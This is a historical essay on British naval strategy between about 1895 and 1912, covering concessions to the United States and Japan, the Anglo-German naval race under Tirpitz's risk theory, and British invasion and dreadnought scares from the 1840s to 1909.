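Britain and Venezuela had argued for decades about the border of British Guiana. In July 1895 the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, told Britain that the United States was practically sovereign on the American continent and that the dispute should go to arbitration. He relied on the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy since 1823 of opposing European expansion in the Americas. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister and foreign secretary, took four months to reply and rejected both the demand for arbitration and the doctrine. On 17 December President Cleveland asked Congress to fund a commission to determine the true border, and said the United States should resist if Britain took land beyond it.

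On 3 January 1896 the Kaiser publicly congratulated the president of the Transvaal, Paul Kruger, on defeating a raid from British territory. British anger turned towards Germany, and on 11 January the cabinet decided to negotiate with the Americans, though Salisbury was reluctant. In 1899 the arbitrators gave Britain about nine-tenths of the disputed land and left Venezuela the mouth of the Orinoco.

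Britain therefore lost little territory, but it accepted that Washington could insist on a say in a dispute between Britain and a South American republic. The American navy, which had one first-class battleship in service when Cleveland spoke, did not force this concession. But the Royal Navy could not secure Canada's land border, which ran for thousands of miles alongside a country with more than ten times Canada's population.

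Britain conceded more in the canal treaty. In 1850 Britain and the United States had each promised not to seek exclusive control of a canal through Central America, according to an official paper in the National Library of New Zealand. John Hay, now secretary of state, and the British ambassador, Lord Pauncefote, agreed on a replacement treaty in February 1900. The Senate amended it so that the United States could fortify the canal, and Britain rejected the changes, according to Infoplease's *Hay-Pauncefote Treaties*.

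Britain and the United States signed a second treaty on 18 November 1901. Its text, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1902), cancelled the agreement of 1850 and gave the United States the exclusive right to manage the canal. The canal was to be open to merchant ships and warships of all nations on equal terms, in war and peace, and nobody could blockade it. The treaty did not mention fortifications, and *Hay-Pauncefote Treaties (1901)*, an encyclopedia entry, interprets this omission as permission to build them.

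In 1898 the battleship *Oregon* took 66 days to steam from San Francisco round South America to Florida. A canal would let the United States follow Mahan's advice to keep its fleet concentrated, and still send it to either ocean. Britain had helped a rising navy solve its worst problem in return for a promise of equal treatment. Despite the promise, Congress exempted American coastal ships from the tolls in 1912, but it repealed the exemption in 1914 after Britain protested. The promise was therefore worth something, though Britain had no means of enforcing it.

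Lord Selborne, the First Lord of the Admiralty, wrote to the viceroy of India in 1901 that he would never quarrel with the United States if he could avoid it, because the Americans could afford to build a larger navy than Britain's. Late in 1904 the Admiralty abolished its South American station and replaced the North America and West Indies squadron with cruisers based in Britain. The Pacific station closed in 1905. From then on British cruisers came to America as visitors, and the US State Department's *Visit of the second cruiser squadron under the command of Prince Louis* contains the letters officials exchanged about one such visit in 1905.

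### The Japanese alliance

In East Asia, Britain's difficulty was Russia, which was extending its hold on Manchuria and was allied with France. On 4 September 1901 Selborne proposed an alliance with Japan. Sugawara (2014), in *A Matter of Imperial Defence*, shows that Selborne expected a war with France and Russia to be fought mainly in the Channel and the Mediterranean, and wanted British battleships there. With Japan as an ally, the two fleets together would have eleven battleships in the East in 1902 against nine French and Russian ones, and Britain would not have to send more.

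Arthur Balfour, soon to be prime minister, thought the proposed alliance with Japan was a bad bargain. He warned in December that Britain could find itself fighting France and Russia all over the world because of "some obscure Russian-Japanese quarrel in Corea". He worried most that Japan would not help defend India, and he preferred an alliance with Germany. Lord Lansdowne, the foreign secretary, answered that an agreement confined to one region was less likely to drag Britain into a war. He also asked whether Britain would stand by while France and Russia destroyed Japan. If it would not, he argued, it might as well say so in advance and get something in return. Balfour's alternative collapsed on 19 December, when the German ambassador told Lansdowne that Germany wanted a full alliance or nothing.

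Lansdowne and the Japanese minister, Hayashi, signed the agreement on 30 January 1902. Under the *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Japan relative to China and Corea* (UK Treaty Series, 1902), each ally's obligations depended on how many enemies the other faced. If Russia alone fought Japan over either ally's interests in China or Korea, Britain would stay neutral and try to keep other countries out. If France joined Russia, Britain would have to fight on Japan's side. The alliance was to last at least five years.

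The naval terms were in a secret note of the same date. The two navies would act together in peacetime as far as possible and use each other's docks and coaling stations. Each government also said it did not intend to relax its efforts to maintain, "so far as may be possible", a force available for the Far East that was superior to any third power's. The qualification gave Britain room to bring ships home.

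When Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in February 1904, the alliance worked as Lansdowne had hoped, and France stayed out because it did not want to fight Britain. Kodet, in *British Policy in China and Russo-Japanese Rivalry in the Far East*, credits the alliance and British cooperation with making Japan's victory possible. They deserve credit for isolating Russia, but Japanese forces still had to win the battles, and Sugawara finds a consensus in the British government that Russia would win. Balfour, by now prime minister, had called Japan's position almost hopeless. In late 1903 Britain had bought two battleships built for Chile, mainly to keep Russia from getting them.

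Britain's accommodation with Japan harmed Korea. The 1902 Anglo-Japanese agreement included a commitment to maintain Korean independence, but it also recognised Japan's special interests in Korea and its right to protect them. Japan made Korea a protectorate in 1905, with British acquiescence, and annexed it in 1910.

### Distance, money and the North Sea

Bywater, a naval journalist, wrote in *Sea Power in the Pacific* (1921) that German shipbuilding had compelled Britain to reduce its distant squadrons from 1900. This is truer of 1904 than of 1901, when Selborne argued for the Japanese alliance by pointing to France and Russia. Bywater may have overlooked this because Britain had recently fought Germany for four years.

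Distance made the American fleet hard to oppose and, for the moment, safe to ignore. At the admirals' ratio of five blockading battleships for every three in port, Britain would have needed twenty to blockade the American twelve, when its whole Mediterranean Fleet had only twelve. The twenty would have had to operate 3,000 miles from home, leaving a gap that France or Germany could have exploited. The German fleet, by contrast, was only a few hundred miles from the English coast, and a British defeat in the North Sea could have led to invasion or starvation.

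Mahan's conditions lead to the same result. The United States and Japan each had a good geographical position, with open ocean between them and the British fleet. Germany's ships could reach the Atlantic only by passing the British Isles, so Britain could contain them from its own ports. Britain was keeping the waters where it had a geographical advantage and giving up the rest.

Britain also had financial reasons to seek accommodation. Naval spending had roughly doubled since 1889, and the Second Boer War cost over £200 million. Sugawara quotes a Foreign Office memorandum of July 1901 arguing that cooperation with Japan could preserve the balance in the Far East without adding to the budget.

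Britain also shared some goals with the countries it conceded to. The Monroe Doctrine kept French and German naval bases out of South America, where Britons had invested heavily, at American taxpayers' expense. Japan wanted Russia out of Korea, and Britain wanted Russia to stop short of Peking. No country could have taken over Britain's work in the North Sea on similar terms. The two friendships also had to be compatible. *On the Periphery of the Russo-Japanese War* (Chapman and Nish, 2004) reports that Selborne's support for the Japanese alliance depended on good relations with Roosevelt's government. Selborne made his proposal ten days before Roosevelt became president, so he must have added that condition later.

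### Retrenchment or decline

Salisbury had thought alliances riskier, advising Queen Victoria that isolation was less dangerous than "being dragged into wars which do not concern us" (quoted in *Between Empire and Continent*, Rose, 2017). History Today's *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Alliance* likewise calls the abandonment of "splendid isolation" dubious. Hargreaves, in *The Anglo-Japanese Alliance 1902-1952*, accepts that the treaty was Britain's first peacetime military alliance of the kind other European powers had, but thinks historians have read too much into that.

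The broader dispute is about British decline. Aaron Friedberg argues in *The Weary Titan* (1988) that Britain gave up its worldwide naval supremacy piecemeal, without properly debating the decision. Paul Kennedy fits the withdrawals into his account of industrial decline. Keith Neilson replied in 1991 that historians had greatly exaggerated British decline before 1914, since no other power had a comparable reach. In *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent argue more generally that declining powers often do well to cut their commitments early.

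Neilson seems right that Britain was still by far the strongest naval power in 1905, and the tonnage figures support this. Sugawara records that in 1901 Balfour privately called Britain "only a third-rate power" for the time being, but the remark is weaker evidence of decline than it sounds, because it survives at second hand and he made it while much of the army was stuck in South Africa.

Friedberg is more convincing about American waters. The United States already made more steel than Britain and could have outbuilt any squadron that Britain sent. Britain would probably have lost its position there anyway, and it was skilful to give it up early and politely. Britain had more choice in East Asia, where it could have paid for more battleships, but it chose to rely on Japan and withdrew its five battleships from China by August 1905. In August 1914, Britain had to ask Japan to help hunt German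 ships in the Pacific, and Japan used the request to enter the war and seize Germany's base at Qingdao.

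## The German naval challenge, 1898 to 1912

Admiral Tirpitz took charge of the German navy office in the summer of 1897. Germany occupied Qingdao that November, and a few weeks later its government asked the Reichstag, the German parliament, for a battle fleet. Germany then had 14 battleships and Britain had 54, according to *The German Fleet* (Hurd, 1915). Only four of the German ships were modern. Each of these carried 680 tons of coal, compared with 1,850 tons in a British battleship of the same age, so they could not fight far from home. Hurd was a British journalist writing in wartime, and his judgements of German policy are hostile, but he reprints the German government's case and lists the ships that each country began building.

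### The risk theory

Tirpitz did not think Germany could beat Britain by attacking its merchant ships. In *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, a letter of February 1896, he expected the British to cut off German cruisers overseas, because Germany had no ports abroad and Britain had ports and coal everywhere. He wanted to keep the battle fleet together in the North Sea.

A memorandum attached to Germany's Navy Law of 1900 explained how a fleet in home waters could protect colonies and trade on the other side of the world. The fleet had to be strong enough that fighting it would endanger even the greatest naval power's "position in the world", but it did not have to be able to win. Britain might destroy it and still lose so many ships that other countries could challenge what was left. A British government that foresaw this would avoid war with Germany and, Tirpitz hoped, make concessions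 to it overseas. This reasoning became known as the risk theory.

A larger fleet can usually concentrate its fire, so it loses fewer ships than the smaller fleet it destroys. Suppose that Britain has 30 battleships, Germany 20 and France 15. By a formula that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, a British fleet that destroys an equally good German one keeps √(30² − 20²), or about 22 ships, and is still larger than the French fleet. If Britain lost 20 ships instead, it would have ten left and France would be stronger. Tirpitz therefore needed his fleet to do more damage than a fleet of its size normally would. He hoped that better training would help, and that the battle would take place near the German island fortress of Heligoland.

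In *The “Risk Fleet”*, a draft memorandum from February 1900, officials at the Imperial Naval Office calculated that the existing law gave Germany a battle fleet one-third as strong as Britain's and that the new law would raise this to two-thirds. They added that Britain had another reason for caution, because it had no army fit to defend England if it lost its home fleet.

The theory rested on three assumptions about Britain. Britain would have no allies, so France or Russia might attack it after a victory over Germany that weakened its navy. It would need some of its battleships elsewhere, so it could not bring them all home. And it could not build ships fast enough to keep the German fleet below two-thirds the size of its own.

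The officials defended the last assumption by arguing that a large navy had to spend much of its money replacing old ships. The English translation of their draft gives these replacements as 11.5 million tons by 1920, which must be ten times too high, since the whole British navy came to about 1.7 million tons in 1905. The argument was weak even with the right figure, because by Hurd's list Britain had begun 27 battleships and armoured cruisers in the previous three years and Germany seven. The officials had a stronger argument about crews, because Germany had conscription and Britain had to attract volunteers.

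### Five Navy Laws

Tirpitz put the size of the fleet into law so that the Reichstag could not reconsider it every year. The table gives the total number of large ships each law provided for, including reserves.

| Law | Battleships | Large cruisers | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 19 | 12 | Set a fixed establishment, to be ready in six years |
| 1900 | 38 | 14 | Doubled the number of battleships |
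| 1906 | 38 | 20 | Restored six cruisers that the Reichstag had refused in 1900 |
| 1908 | 38 | 20 | Cut a battleship's service life from 25 years to 20 |
| 1912 | 41 | 20 | Kept a third battle squadron fully manned |

Early in 1899 Tirpitz assured a Reichstag committee that nobody was planning a new navy law, but the government announced one later that year. The Boer War had turned German opinion against Britain, and British warships then seized the German mail steamer *Bundesrat* off Africa on suspicion of carrying supplies to the Boers. Britain apologised, but the Reichstag passed the law in June 1900. The laws of 1906 and 1912 followed quarrels over Morocco in which Britain had supported France.

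The law of 1908 was important even though it left the totals unchanged. A fleet of 58 large ships that each last 20 years needs nearly three replacements a year, indefinitely. Epkenhans, in *German Naval Strategy in World War I and World War II*, argues that this automatic renewal deprived parliament of much of its control over the budget. The law also let Tirpitz begin four ships a year until 1911. Hurd points out that the navy counted old coast-defence ships of about 4,000 tons as battleships, so it could replace each worn-out one with a battleship of 25,000 tons.

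Germany's navy law of 1912 added only three battleships, and Churchill told the Commons that its main feature was the increase in ships ready to fight. The number of battleships and large cruisers in full commission would rise from 21 to 33, and nearly four-fifths of the navy would be ready to fight at any time of year. The navy would also build 72 submarines.

### The fear of another Copenhagen

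Until the German fleet was large enough to deter Britain, it gave Britain a reason to attack. Tirpitz called this period the danger zone. In 1807 Britain had demanded that neutral Denmark hand over its fleet, to keep it from Napoleon. When the Danes refused, Britain bombarded Copenhagen and took the ships. Many Germans expected Britain to do the same to them. *The Copenhagen Complex* (Steinberg, 1966) studies this fear.

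German fear of a British attack was acute in the winter of 1904 to 1905, when the German ambassador to London had to assure the Kaiser that Britain was not about to attack. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said in a speech that the navy would strike before the other side had read in the newspapers that war had begun. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, suggested to Edward VII that Britain should "Copenhagen" the German fleet. By Fisher's account, the king told him he must be mad, and no British government adopted the idea.

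The Germans exaggerated the danger, but it did follow from their own plan. Tirpitz needed Britain to pay little attention until the fleet was ready, but he also needed the German public to demand ships, which was easier if people were angry with Britain. His officers and professors toured the country giving lectures, and the Navy League, which campaigned for a larger fleet, had almost a million members. British officers could read all this publicity, including a public discussion in 1900 by Admiral von der Goltz, a former head of the naval staff, of how Germany might fight Britain's home squadrons.

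### HMS Dreadnought

A battleship of 1900 typically had four heavy guns and a dozen or more lighter ones. At Tsushima in 1905 the Japanese and Russian fleets fought at longer ranges than most officers had thought possible, and the lighter guns mattered less. Fisher's *Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns and no medium ones. Turbines gave it a speed of 21 knots, about three more than most battleships. Commander William Sims, an American gunnery expert, explained the design in a report for President Roosevelt, writing that new methods of aiming had made heavy guns far more accurate, while light shells could not hurt a crew behind thick armour.

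Sims was answering Mahan, who thought navies were making good ships obsolete too soon. British critics said Fisher had thrown away Britain's lead by building the Dreadnought. Between 1897 and 1905 Britain had begun building 62 battleships and armoured cruisers and Germany 21, but if only dreadnoughts counted, both countries had to start again from nothing.

As the critics said, the older ships lost value, but building more of them would not have prevented this. The Americans had designed an all-big-gun ship before Britain laid down the *Dreadnought*, and Japan was planning one with 10-inch and 12-inch guns, so Walker's old rule of waiting for a rival to move first had become riskier.

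Moving first also gained Britain time. According to Hurd, Germany laid down no battleships between the summer of 1905 and July 1907, while its designers started again. Its first two dreadnoughts were complete in May 1910, more than three years after HMS Dreadnought. They cost about 50 percent more than the battleships before them, and they were too big for the Kiel Canal, which joined the German navy's bases on the Baltic and the North Sea. The widened canal did not open until June 1914.

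After 1906, an older battleship could not safely fight a dreadnought, but it could still fight other old battleships, guard the Channel or escort troops, and Britain had more of them. The Churchill Archives Centre therefore goes too far in describing every other battleship as effectively obsolete. Churchill relied on the older ships when he settled for a 60 per cent margin in 1912. Fisher's decision gave up part of an advantage that Britain would soon have lost anyway, and in return Britain got a head start in the new type.

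### Ships and money

Britain then let its head start shrink. The Liberals took office in December 1905 and hoped smaller programmes would encourage other countries to build less. Hurd lists these dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by budget year, so some ships appear a few months before work on them began. The running totals are sums of his figures.

| Budget year | Begun by Britain | Begun by Germany | British total | German total |
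|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 13 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 | 25 | 17 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 | 30 | 21 |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 | 39 | 26 |

In early 1909 Germany had built or begun three-quarters as many of the new ships as Britain, which was more than Tirpitz had planned for. After a public panic that year, Britain ordered eight more. By 1914 the German total was exactly two-thirds of the British one, or 62 per cent if the British total includes three ships that Australia, New Zealand and the Malay States paid for. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) gives 26 German ships to 45 British ones at the outbreak of war, or 58 per cent.

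Tirpitz came close to his target ratio in new ships, although Germany had only about half as many ships as Britain when older ships dating from 1897 onward are included. Even Churchill's standard of 16 British dreadnoughts for every ten German ones would have left Germany with 62.5 per cent of Britain's number. The risk theory was failing for other reasons, so Britain did not need to build vastly more ships to defeat it.

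Germany struggled to pay for the ships it built. In 1898–99 it spent £2.6 million on new ships and guns, while Britain spent £8.1 million (Hansard, 1911). By 1902–03 it was spending £4.7 million, nearly half of what Britain spent that year. McKenna, the First Lord, told the Commons that the laws of 1906 and 1908 had raised Germany's planned naval spending for the decade from £11.3 million a year to about £20.4 million (Hansard, 1911). He also reported that the German navy had added 19,245 men since 1904–05, while the British navy had added 510. These numbers support what Tirpitz's officials had predicted about crews, though Fisher had eased Britain's shortage by scrapping old ships and moving their men to newer ones.

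The German empire's debt rose from 2.3 billion marks in 1900 to 4.8 billion in 1910. The German states kept most direct taxes, and when Chancellor Bülow tried to tax inheritances in 1909, the Conservatives helped to defeat him and he resigned. In the same year the British government proposed higher taxes on large incomes and on land, and got them through after fighting the House of Lords and winning an election. Tirpitz's assumption that Britain could not keep up had proved wrong by 1910 at the latest.

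### Friends and home waters

The other two assumptions failed earlier. Britain allied with Japan in 1902, settled with France in 1904, and reached an agreement with Russia in 1907 over Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet. The French and Russian agreements, known as ententes, did not oblige anyone to fight. But the risk theory depended on a third navy that would attack a weakened Britain, and by 1907 the French were friendly and most of the Russian fleet had been sunk.

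Britain also brought its battleships home. In the redistribution of 1904 and 1905, the battleships from China and four from the Mediterranean joined a Channel Fleet of 17, and another eight were based at Gibraltar, within a few days' sailing. In 1912 Churchill withdrew the remaining battleships from Malta, and France moved its own from Brest to the Mediterranean, leaving its northern coast open. In August 1914 Britain therefore felt bound to promise not to let the German fleet attack that coast.

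Historians disagree about how much of this was a response to Germany. Lord Selborne told the cabinet in October 1902 that the German fleet must be meant for a war with Britain, because armies would decide any war between Germany and its neighbours. But 1914-1918-online reports that fears of France and Russia still drove British naval policy until well after 1906, and that many naval historians now give the naval race with Germany a smaller part in that policy. Britain also closed distant stations to save money. The German fleet probably made the ententes more attractive to Britain but was not their main cause. Either way, Tirpitz's plan suffered, because it depended on quarrels between other countries that he could not prolong.

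### Haldane's visit and the return to the army

In February 1912 the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for a settlement. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war and to help it gain colonies. Britain wanted Germany to cut its naval programme, but the Kaiser had just announced a new Navy Law.

Epkenhans explains why Britain and Germany could not agree. If Britain had promised neutrality, Germany could have expected to beat France and Russia and dominate the Continent, which would have left Britain in more danger. If Germany had given up ships without that promise, its government would have had nothing to show for years of expense. Tirpitz also opposed any deal and had influence with the Kaiser. Both governments might have saved money through an agreement that only limited ships, but Germany saw its fleet as the one thing it could trade for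 neutrality.

By then German leaders were more worried about the French and Russian armies. The Reichstag enlarged the German army in 1912 and again in 1913, while the navy did not get the extra money it asked for. According to Herwig's *Introduction* to the fleet's history, construction was eight battleships and seven large cruisers behind schedule, and the full fleet could not have been ready before 1922. Early in 1914 even Tirpitz admitted that Britain had won the race. That June a British squadron visited Kiel for the first time in ten years. Its admiral signalled "Friends today, friends in the future, friends forever!" to the German fleet as he left.

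### What the fleet was for

Ganz notes in *Colonial Policy and the Imperial German Navy* that many historians put domestic politics first among Tirpitz's motives. Eckart Kehr made this argument around 1930, and Volker Berghahn developed it in the 1970s. They saw the fleet as a way to unite the middle classes behind the monarchy and weaken the demand for reform. The best evidence is an 1895 letter in which Tirpitz called overseas expansion a "strong palliative" against the Social Democrats. But most of that letter is about trade and power, and expansion did not stop the Social Democrats from becoming the largest party in the Reichstag in 1912.

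Other historians think Germany wanted to replace Britain as the leading world power, or at least equal it. In 1899 Tirpitz promised the Kaiser that the finished fleet would take away Britain's wish to attack and let him conduct a "great overseas policy". Tirpitz tended to give each audience the reason it would like best, so no single statement of his is enough to show which historians are right.

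Germany was also vulnerable at sea. By 1914 it imported between a fifth and a quarter of its food, mostly by ship, and the memorandum of 1900 warned that even one year of unsuccessful naval war would destroy its trade. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, still blamed British hostility and German diplomacy for what followed, though he had a strong motive to defend his life's work.

Germany's insecurity about its trade was reasonable, but the fleet was a poor answer to it. According to figures in Epkenhans, German output nearly doubled between 1875 and 1900. During that time Germany had little more than a coastal navy, and its merchants used sea lanes that Britain policed. Their trade was in serious danger only if Germany fought Britain, and the fleet made war more likely. A government mainly concerned with imports would have had good reason to accept a limit on battleships in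 return for better relations with Britain. Tirpitz advised against such a limit in 1910, telling the Kaiser that Germany's position as a world power depended on the risk its fleet posed to Britain. This advice is the best evidence that ambition mattered more to him than the safety of trade.

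## Naval scares, from the 1840s to the dreadnought panic of 1909

In March 1909 British party leaders told the House of Commons that Germany could have 17, 21 or 25 dreadnoughts in service by the spring of 1912, but by then it had only nine. The alarm over these forecasts was the last big naval scare before the First World War. O'Shea describes such scares as short bursts of intense political activity on the navy's behalf, in newspapers, Parliament and private letters.

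### Turrets ordered early

Germany's Navy Laws fixed the year in which it would start building each ship. In the autumn of 1908, reports reached London that German firms had orders for four ships of the next year's programme. By November, according to *Intelligence information and the 1909 naval scare* (Seligmann, 2010), the Admiralty was hearing that the firms were already assembling materials for ships they were not supposed to begin until the following April.

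Early orders mattered because guns, gun mountings and armour delayed a battleship more than its hull did. McKenna, the First Lord, explained in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1909) that shipyards and engine works had merchant customers in peacetime, but only navies bought heavy guns, so fewer factories could make them. A builder who collected these parts before laying the keel could finish sooner. British officials could therefore know when a German keel was laid without knowing when the ship would be ready.

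McKenna also described how fast German industry had grown. Two years earlier Germany had almost no berths large enough to build a dreadnought. It now had 14, with three more under construction, and its arms firms could supply the parts for eight battleships in a year. Some of the warnings about German gun factories came from H. H. Mulliner, managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, which made heavy guns and wanted naval orders. He had been writing to the Admiralty since 1906. David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip".

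Radicals at the time, and many historians since, believed that the navy's supporters had invented the danger to get more ships. Seligmann shows that the Admiralty was receiving reports of secret early orders, and the orders were real. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises the article as arguing that Germany ordered battleships ahead of schedule and the Admiralty interpreted this as acceleration. Tirpitz said he had placed two contracts early to get a better price from the builders. The Admiralty had good information about the orders but drew the wrong conclusion about when the ships would be finished.

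### Thirteen, seventeen, twenty-one

Germany had five dreadnoughts and battlecruisers under construction in March 1908, and its programme for 1908–09 added four. McKenna also counted the four ships ordered early, so he expected Germany to have 13 in 1911. If Germany also hurried the next four, it would have 17 by April 1912.

Arthur Balfour, now leader of the opposition, believed Germany had laid down the four early ships in November 1908, for a total of eight that year. He assumed each would take two years to build. If Germany laid down four more in 1909, its total would reach 17; if it laid down eight, the total would be 21. Four more begun in April 1910 could bring the larger total to 25 two years later. Hansard records a minister's admission that the government knew little about the four early ships. He said Germany had laid down one and had not laid down two others, but he knew nothing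 about the fourth.

The table compares these forecasts with the number of ships actually in commission, counting battlecruisers as dreadnoughts.

| End of month | Germany: government forecast | Germany: Balfour's fear | Germany: actual | Britain: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1911 | 9 | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| November 1911 | 13 | 17 | 9 | 14 |
| March 1912 | 13, possibly 17 | 21, possibly 25 | 9 | 15 |

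Asquith, the prime minister, called it "a certainty" that Germany would have 13 ships by the spring of 1912, but it had only nine by then. Germany had told his government that it did not plan to speed up its programme. Asquith said he believed this, but he would not treat it as a binding promise. Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that Germany would have 13 ships in 1912, and it commissioned the thirteenth that October.

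Most of the error came from wrong estimates of building times. In 1908 Asquith told the Commons that Germany took 30 months to build a dreadnought and Britain took 24. A year later he withdrew the estimate because German yards and gun factories had grown so much. But most of the German ships took longer than 30 months. Germany commissioned its first two dreadnoughts for trials after 26 or 27 months, but the next two took about 35, and the *Oldenburg*, one of the ships that caused the panic, took from March 1909 to May 1912. Balfour insisted on assuming two years for both countries. He admitted that recent British ships had taken between 27 and 29 months, but most German ones took even longer, so his apparently fair assumption made Germany look much stronger than it was.

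The politicians were counting building slips and gun turrets, which could show how many ships Germany was able to start but not how quickly it would finish them. No German dreadnought was in service yet, so they could not check their estimates against a completed ship.

### How four ships became eight

The Cabinet had argued about the programme all winter. McKenna and the Sea Lords, the navy's senior officers, wanted six dreadnoughts, while Lloyd George and Churchill wanted four, to leave more money for social reform. In February Asquith proposed that Britain should begin four in the coming financial year and take the power to order parts for four more, which it would lay down on 1 April 1910 if Germany's progress required them. This allowed the Admiralty to start preparing for eight ships while the ministers who wanted to spend less could say they had agreed to four.

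The ministers' speeches then caused much of the panic. The Spectator (1909) found their forecasts "so confused and so tentative" that it declined to discuss them. A correspondent in The Spectator's *The Naval Situation* (1909) was astonished, because everyone had recently agreed that the navy met the two-power standard and would do so for another two or three years. Sir John Fisher, still the professional head of the navy, had told the public sixteen months earlier to "Sleep quiet in your beds" (The Spectator, *News of the Week*, 1909). But he now pressed ministers for eight ships and fed information to sympathetic journalists.

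The Conservative politician George Wyndham supplied the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait". His party took it up and held Croydon at the end of March with a much larger majority. New Zealand offered to pay for a ship. *The Admiralty, Popular Navalism, and the Journalist as Middleman, 1884-1914* (Cesario, 2016) quotes James Blyth's novel *The Swoop of the Vulture*, which advised readers to give up education and old age pensions for a navy that could "terrorise the world".

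In July, McKenna made a further statement on the year's armoured ships (Hansard, *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*), and the government decided to build the second four. By then Austria-Hungary and Italy were also planning dreadnoughts, which gave the government a reason to build that did not depend on the German forecast. Churchill later joked that the Admiralty had asked for six ships, the economists had offered four, and they had compromised on eight. The navy's budget rose from about £32.3 million in 1908–09 to about £35.1 million the next year. For 1910–11 McKenna asked for £40.6 million (Hansard, 1910), a quarter more than two years earlier.

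### The French invasion scares

In the 1840s Britons feared that steamers would let France land an army on the English coast before the Royal Navy could respond. In 1844, the year Britain and France quarrelled over Tahiti, the Prince de Joinville, an admiral and a son of King Louis Philippe, discussed in a pamphlet what steam could do for France. In January 1847 the Duke of Wellington wrote to General Burgoyne that steam had exposed every part of the British coast that a ship could approach. A newspaper published the letter a year later, and The Spectator reprinted it. Another press article, *The Duke of Wellington on the State of Our National Defences*, gave the number of troops available at home as only 9,000 to 10,000.

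The government began building fortified harbours, including one on Alderney in the Channel Islands. In February 1848 it also proposed to raise income tax from seven pence in the pound to a shilling, partly for defence, but had to drop the increase after protests. That month a revolution overthrew Louis Philippe, who landed in Sussex as a refugee in March.

The second scare followed Louis Napoleon's seizure of power in December 1851. Newspapers and officers warned that he might want revenge for Waterloo. Lord John Russell's government proposed a local militia, Palmerston persuaded the Commons to demand a stronger one, and Russell resigned. The next government revived the militia. In 1854 Britain and France went to war as allies.

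The *Gloire* and Napoleon III's war with Austria set off the third scare in 1859. Britain responded with forts, ironclads and more than 100,000 volunteer soldiers. Lord Welby's preface to *The Political Writings of Richard Cobden* (1903) puts yearly spending on the army and navy at £16 million in 1850 and £26 million in 1864, though the scares caused only part of that increase. France never invaded, but the fear about its ships had some basis, since France had more ironclads in service than Britain for a few weeks in 1862.

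That year Cobden attacked all three episodes in *The three panics*. He argued that no French ruler had intended to invade, that the idea of a surprise landing was absurd, and that the army and navy gained from every alarm. The Spectator, in its own *The Three Panics*, accepted much of this but thought it missed the point, because people had feared what France had the power to do, whatever its emperor wanted, and disliked depending on his goodwill. The magazine still wanted less waste. It compared spending on the Alderney works, which had cost a million pounds and would cost two million more, to throwing the money into the sea.

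Cobden was right about Napoleon's intentions, but nobody could have proved it in 1859, and Napoleon could have changed his mind. Cobden's opponents had a similar difficulty, because they couldn't say how much French power was too much. In December 1859, Marx argued in *The Invasion Panic in England* that a well-managed panic helped a government by distracting people from electoral reform. That may explain why ministers welcomed some alarm, but it doesn't fit 1852 well, because the scare that year helped bring down a government.

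### Stead and "The Truth about the Navy"

In 1884, the year the Cobden Club reissued *The three panics*, W. T. Stead started another naval scare in the *Pall Mall Gazette*, the London evening newspaper he edited. That summer Lord Northbrook, the First Lord, had told Parliament that if the navy received more money he would not know how to spend it. In September Stead published "The Truth about the Navy", claiming that France had almost caught up in modern ironclads, that British guns were out of date and that the coaling stations had little protection. Much of his information came from serving officers, among them Captain Fisher, who would be running the navy in 1909.

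In December Northbrook announced about £5.5 million of extra spending over several years on ships, guns and coaling stations. Stead was right about the guns, as the war scare with Russia showed the next year, and a royal commission had already reported that the coaling stations were badly defended. He was too pessimistic about the French fleet, since Britain had twice as many battleships as France. Counting only the newest ships made Britain's lead look much smaller, just as counting only dreadnoughts did in 1909.

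Cesario treats Stead's campaign as the first substantial example of lasting cooperation between officers and journalists, whom members of Parliament later joined. Officers could not easily campaign in public, so they supplied information to editors, who had readers but no access to Admiralty papers.

### Who gained from alarm

An officer who asked for more ships would be safer in a war if he got them, and his career might benefit in peacetime. Mulliner's firm needed orders, editors wanted to sell newspapers, and the opposition could accuse ministers of neglect. Each could, without lying, pass on the worst plausible estimate and leave out the doubts, so it sounded like a fact by the time it came up in a by-election.

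Forecasts were also hard to refute in time. Nobody could know in 1909 how many ships Germany would have in 1912, but Britain had to order its own within months. When Germany built fewer than forecast, people who had demanded eight new dreadnoughts could still say that British building had discouraged Germany.

O'Shea points out that the scares of 1888 and 1893 came as earlier building programmes were ending, which suggests that their timing depended as much on budgets at home as on events abroad. But he thinks it unfair to accuse any one group of manipulating the public, because the groups disagreed among themselves and readers were not so naive. He quotes Earl Spencer, First Lord of the Admiralty in 1894, who complained that a scare raised "false issues" and that people would give it the credit for whatever he did, although he had wanted to strengthen the navy all along.

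Ministers had more to fear from building too few ships than too many, because a defeat at sea would have ruined them, while a few unnecessary battleships cost each taxpayer a little. But taxpayers stopped Russell's increase in 1848, and Liberal members of Parliament forced Palmerston to accept cuts in 1862. Such resistance became rarer after 1884, when more people followed naval news and more of them could vote. One member complained in Hansard of "expert intimidation of this House", because ministers repeatedly had to say whether the Admiralty's officers had approved their budgets.

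### The case for building too many

The best defence of the scares is that building too few ships would have been a worse mistake than building too many. The four extra dreadnoughts of 1909 cost about £8 million. Suppose that losing control of the North Sea would have cost Britain £1,000 million, or roughly half a year's national income. The ships were then worth buying if they reduced the chance of that defeat by more than 0.8 percentage points. Balfour could therefore have been right to want them even if his figure of 21 German ships was wrong.

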